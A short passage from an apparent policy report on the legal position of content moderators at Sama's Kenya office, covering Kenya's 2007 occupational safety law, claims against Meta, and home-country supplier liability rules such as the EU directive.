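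Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 makes whoever runs a workplace responsible for the safety, health and welfare of the people in it. For workers at Sama's office, that was most obviously Sama, so the moderators have had to argue that Meta was their employer too. Think Global Health reports that African moderators also complain that governments lack rules requiring companies to protect moderators' mental health.

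Governments that want outsourcing jobs have reason to worry that stricter rules might drive the work elsewhere. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta for this reason. Developers' home countries could reduce the problem by making them legally responsible for suppliers abroad. The EU adopted such a directive for very large companies in 2024 but has since moved to narrow and delay it.
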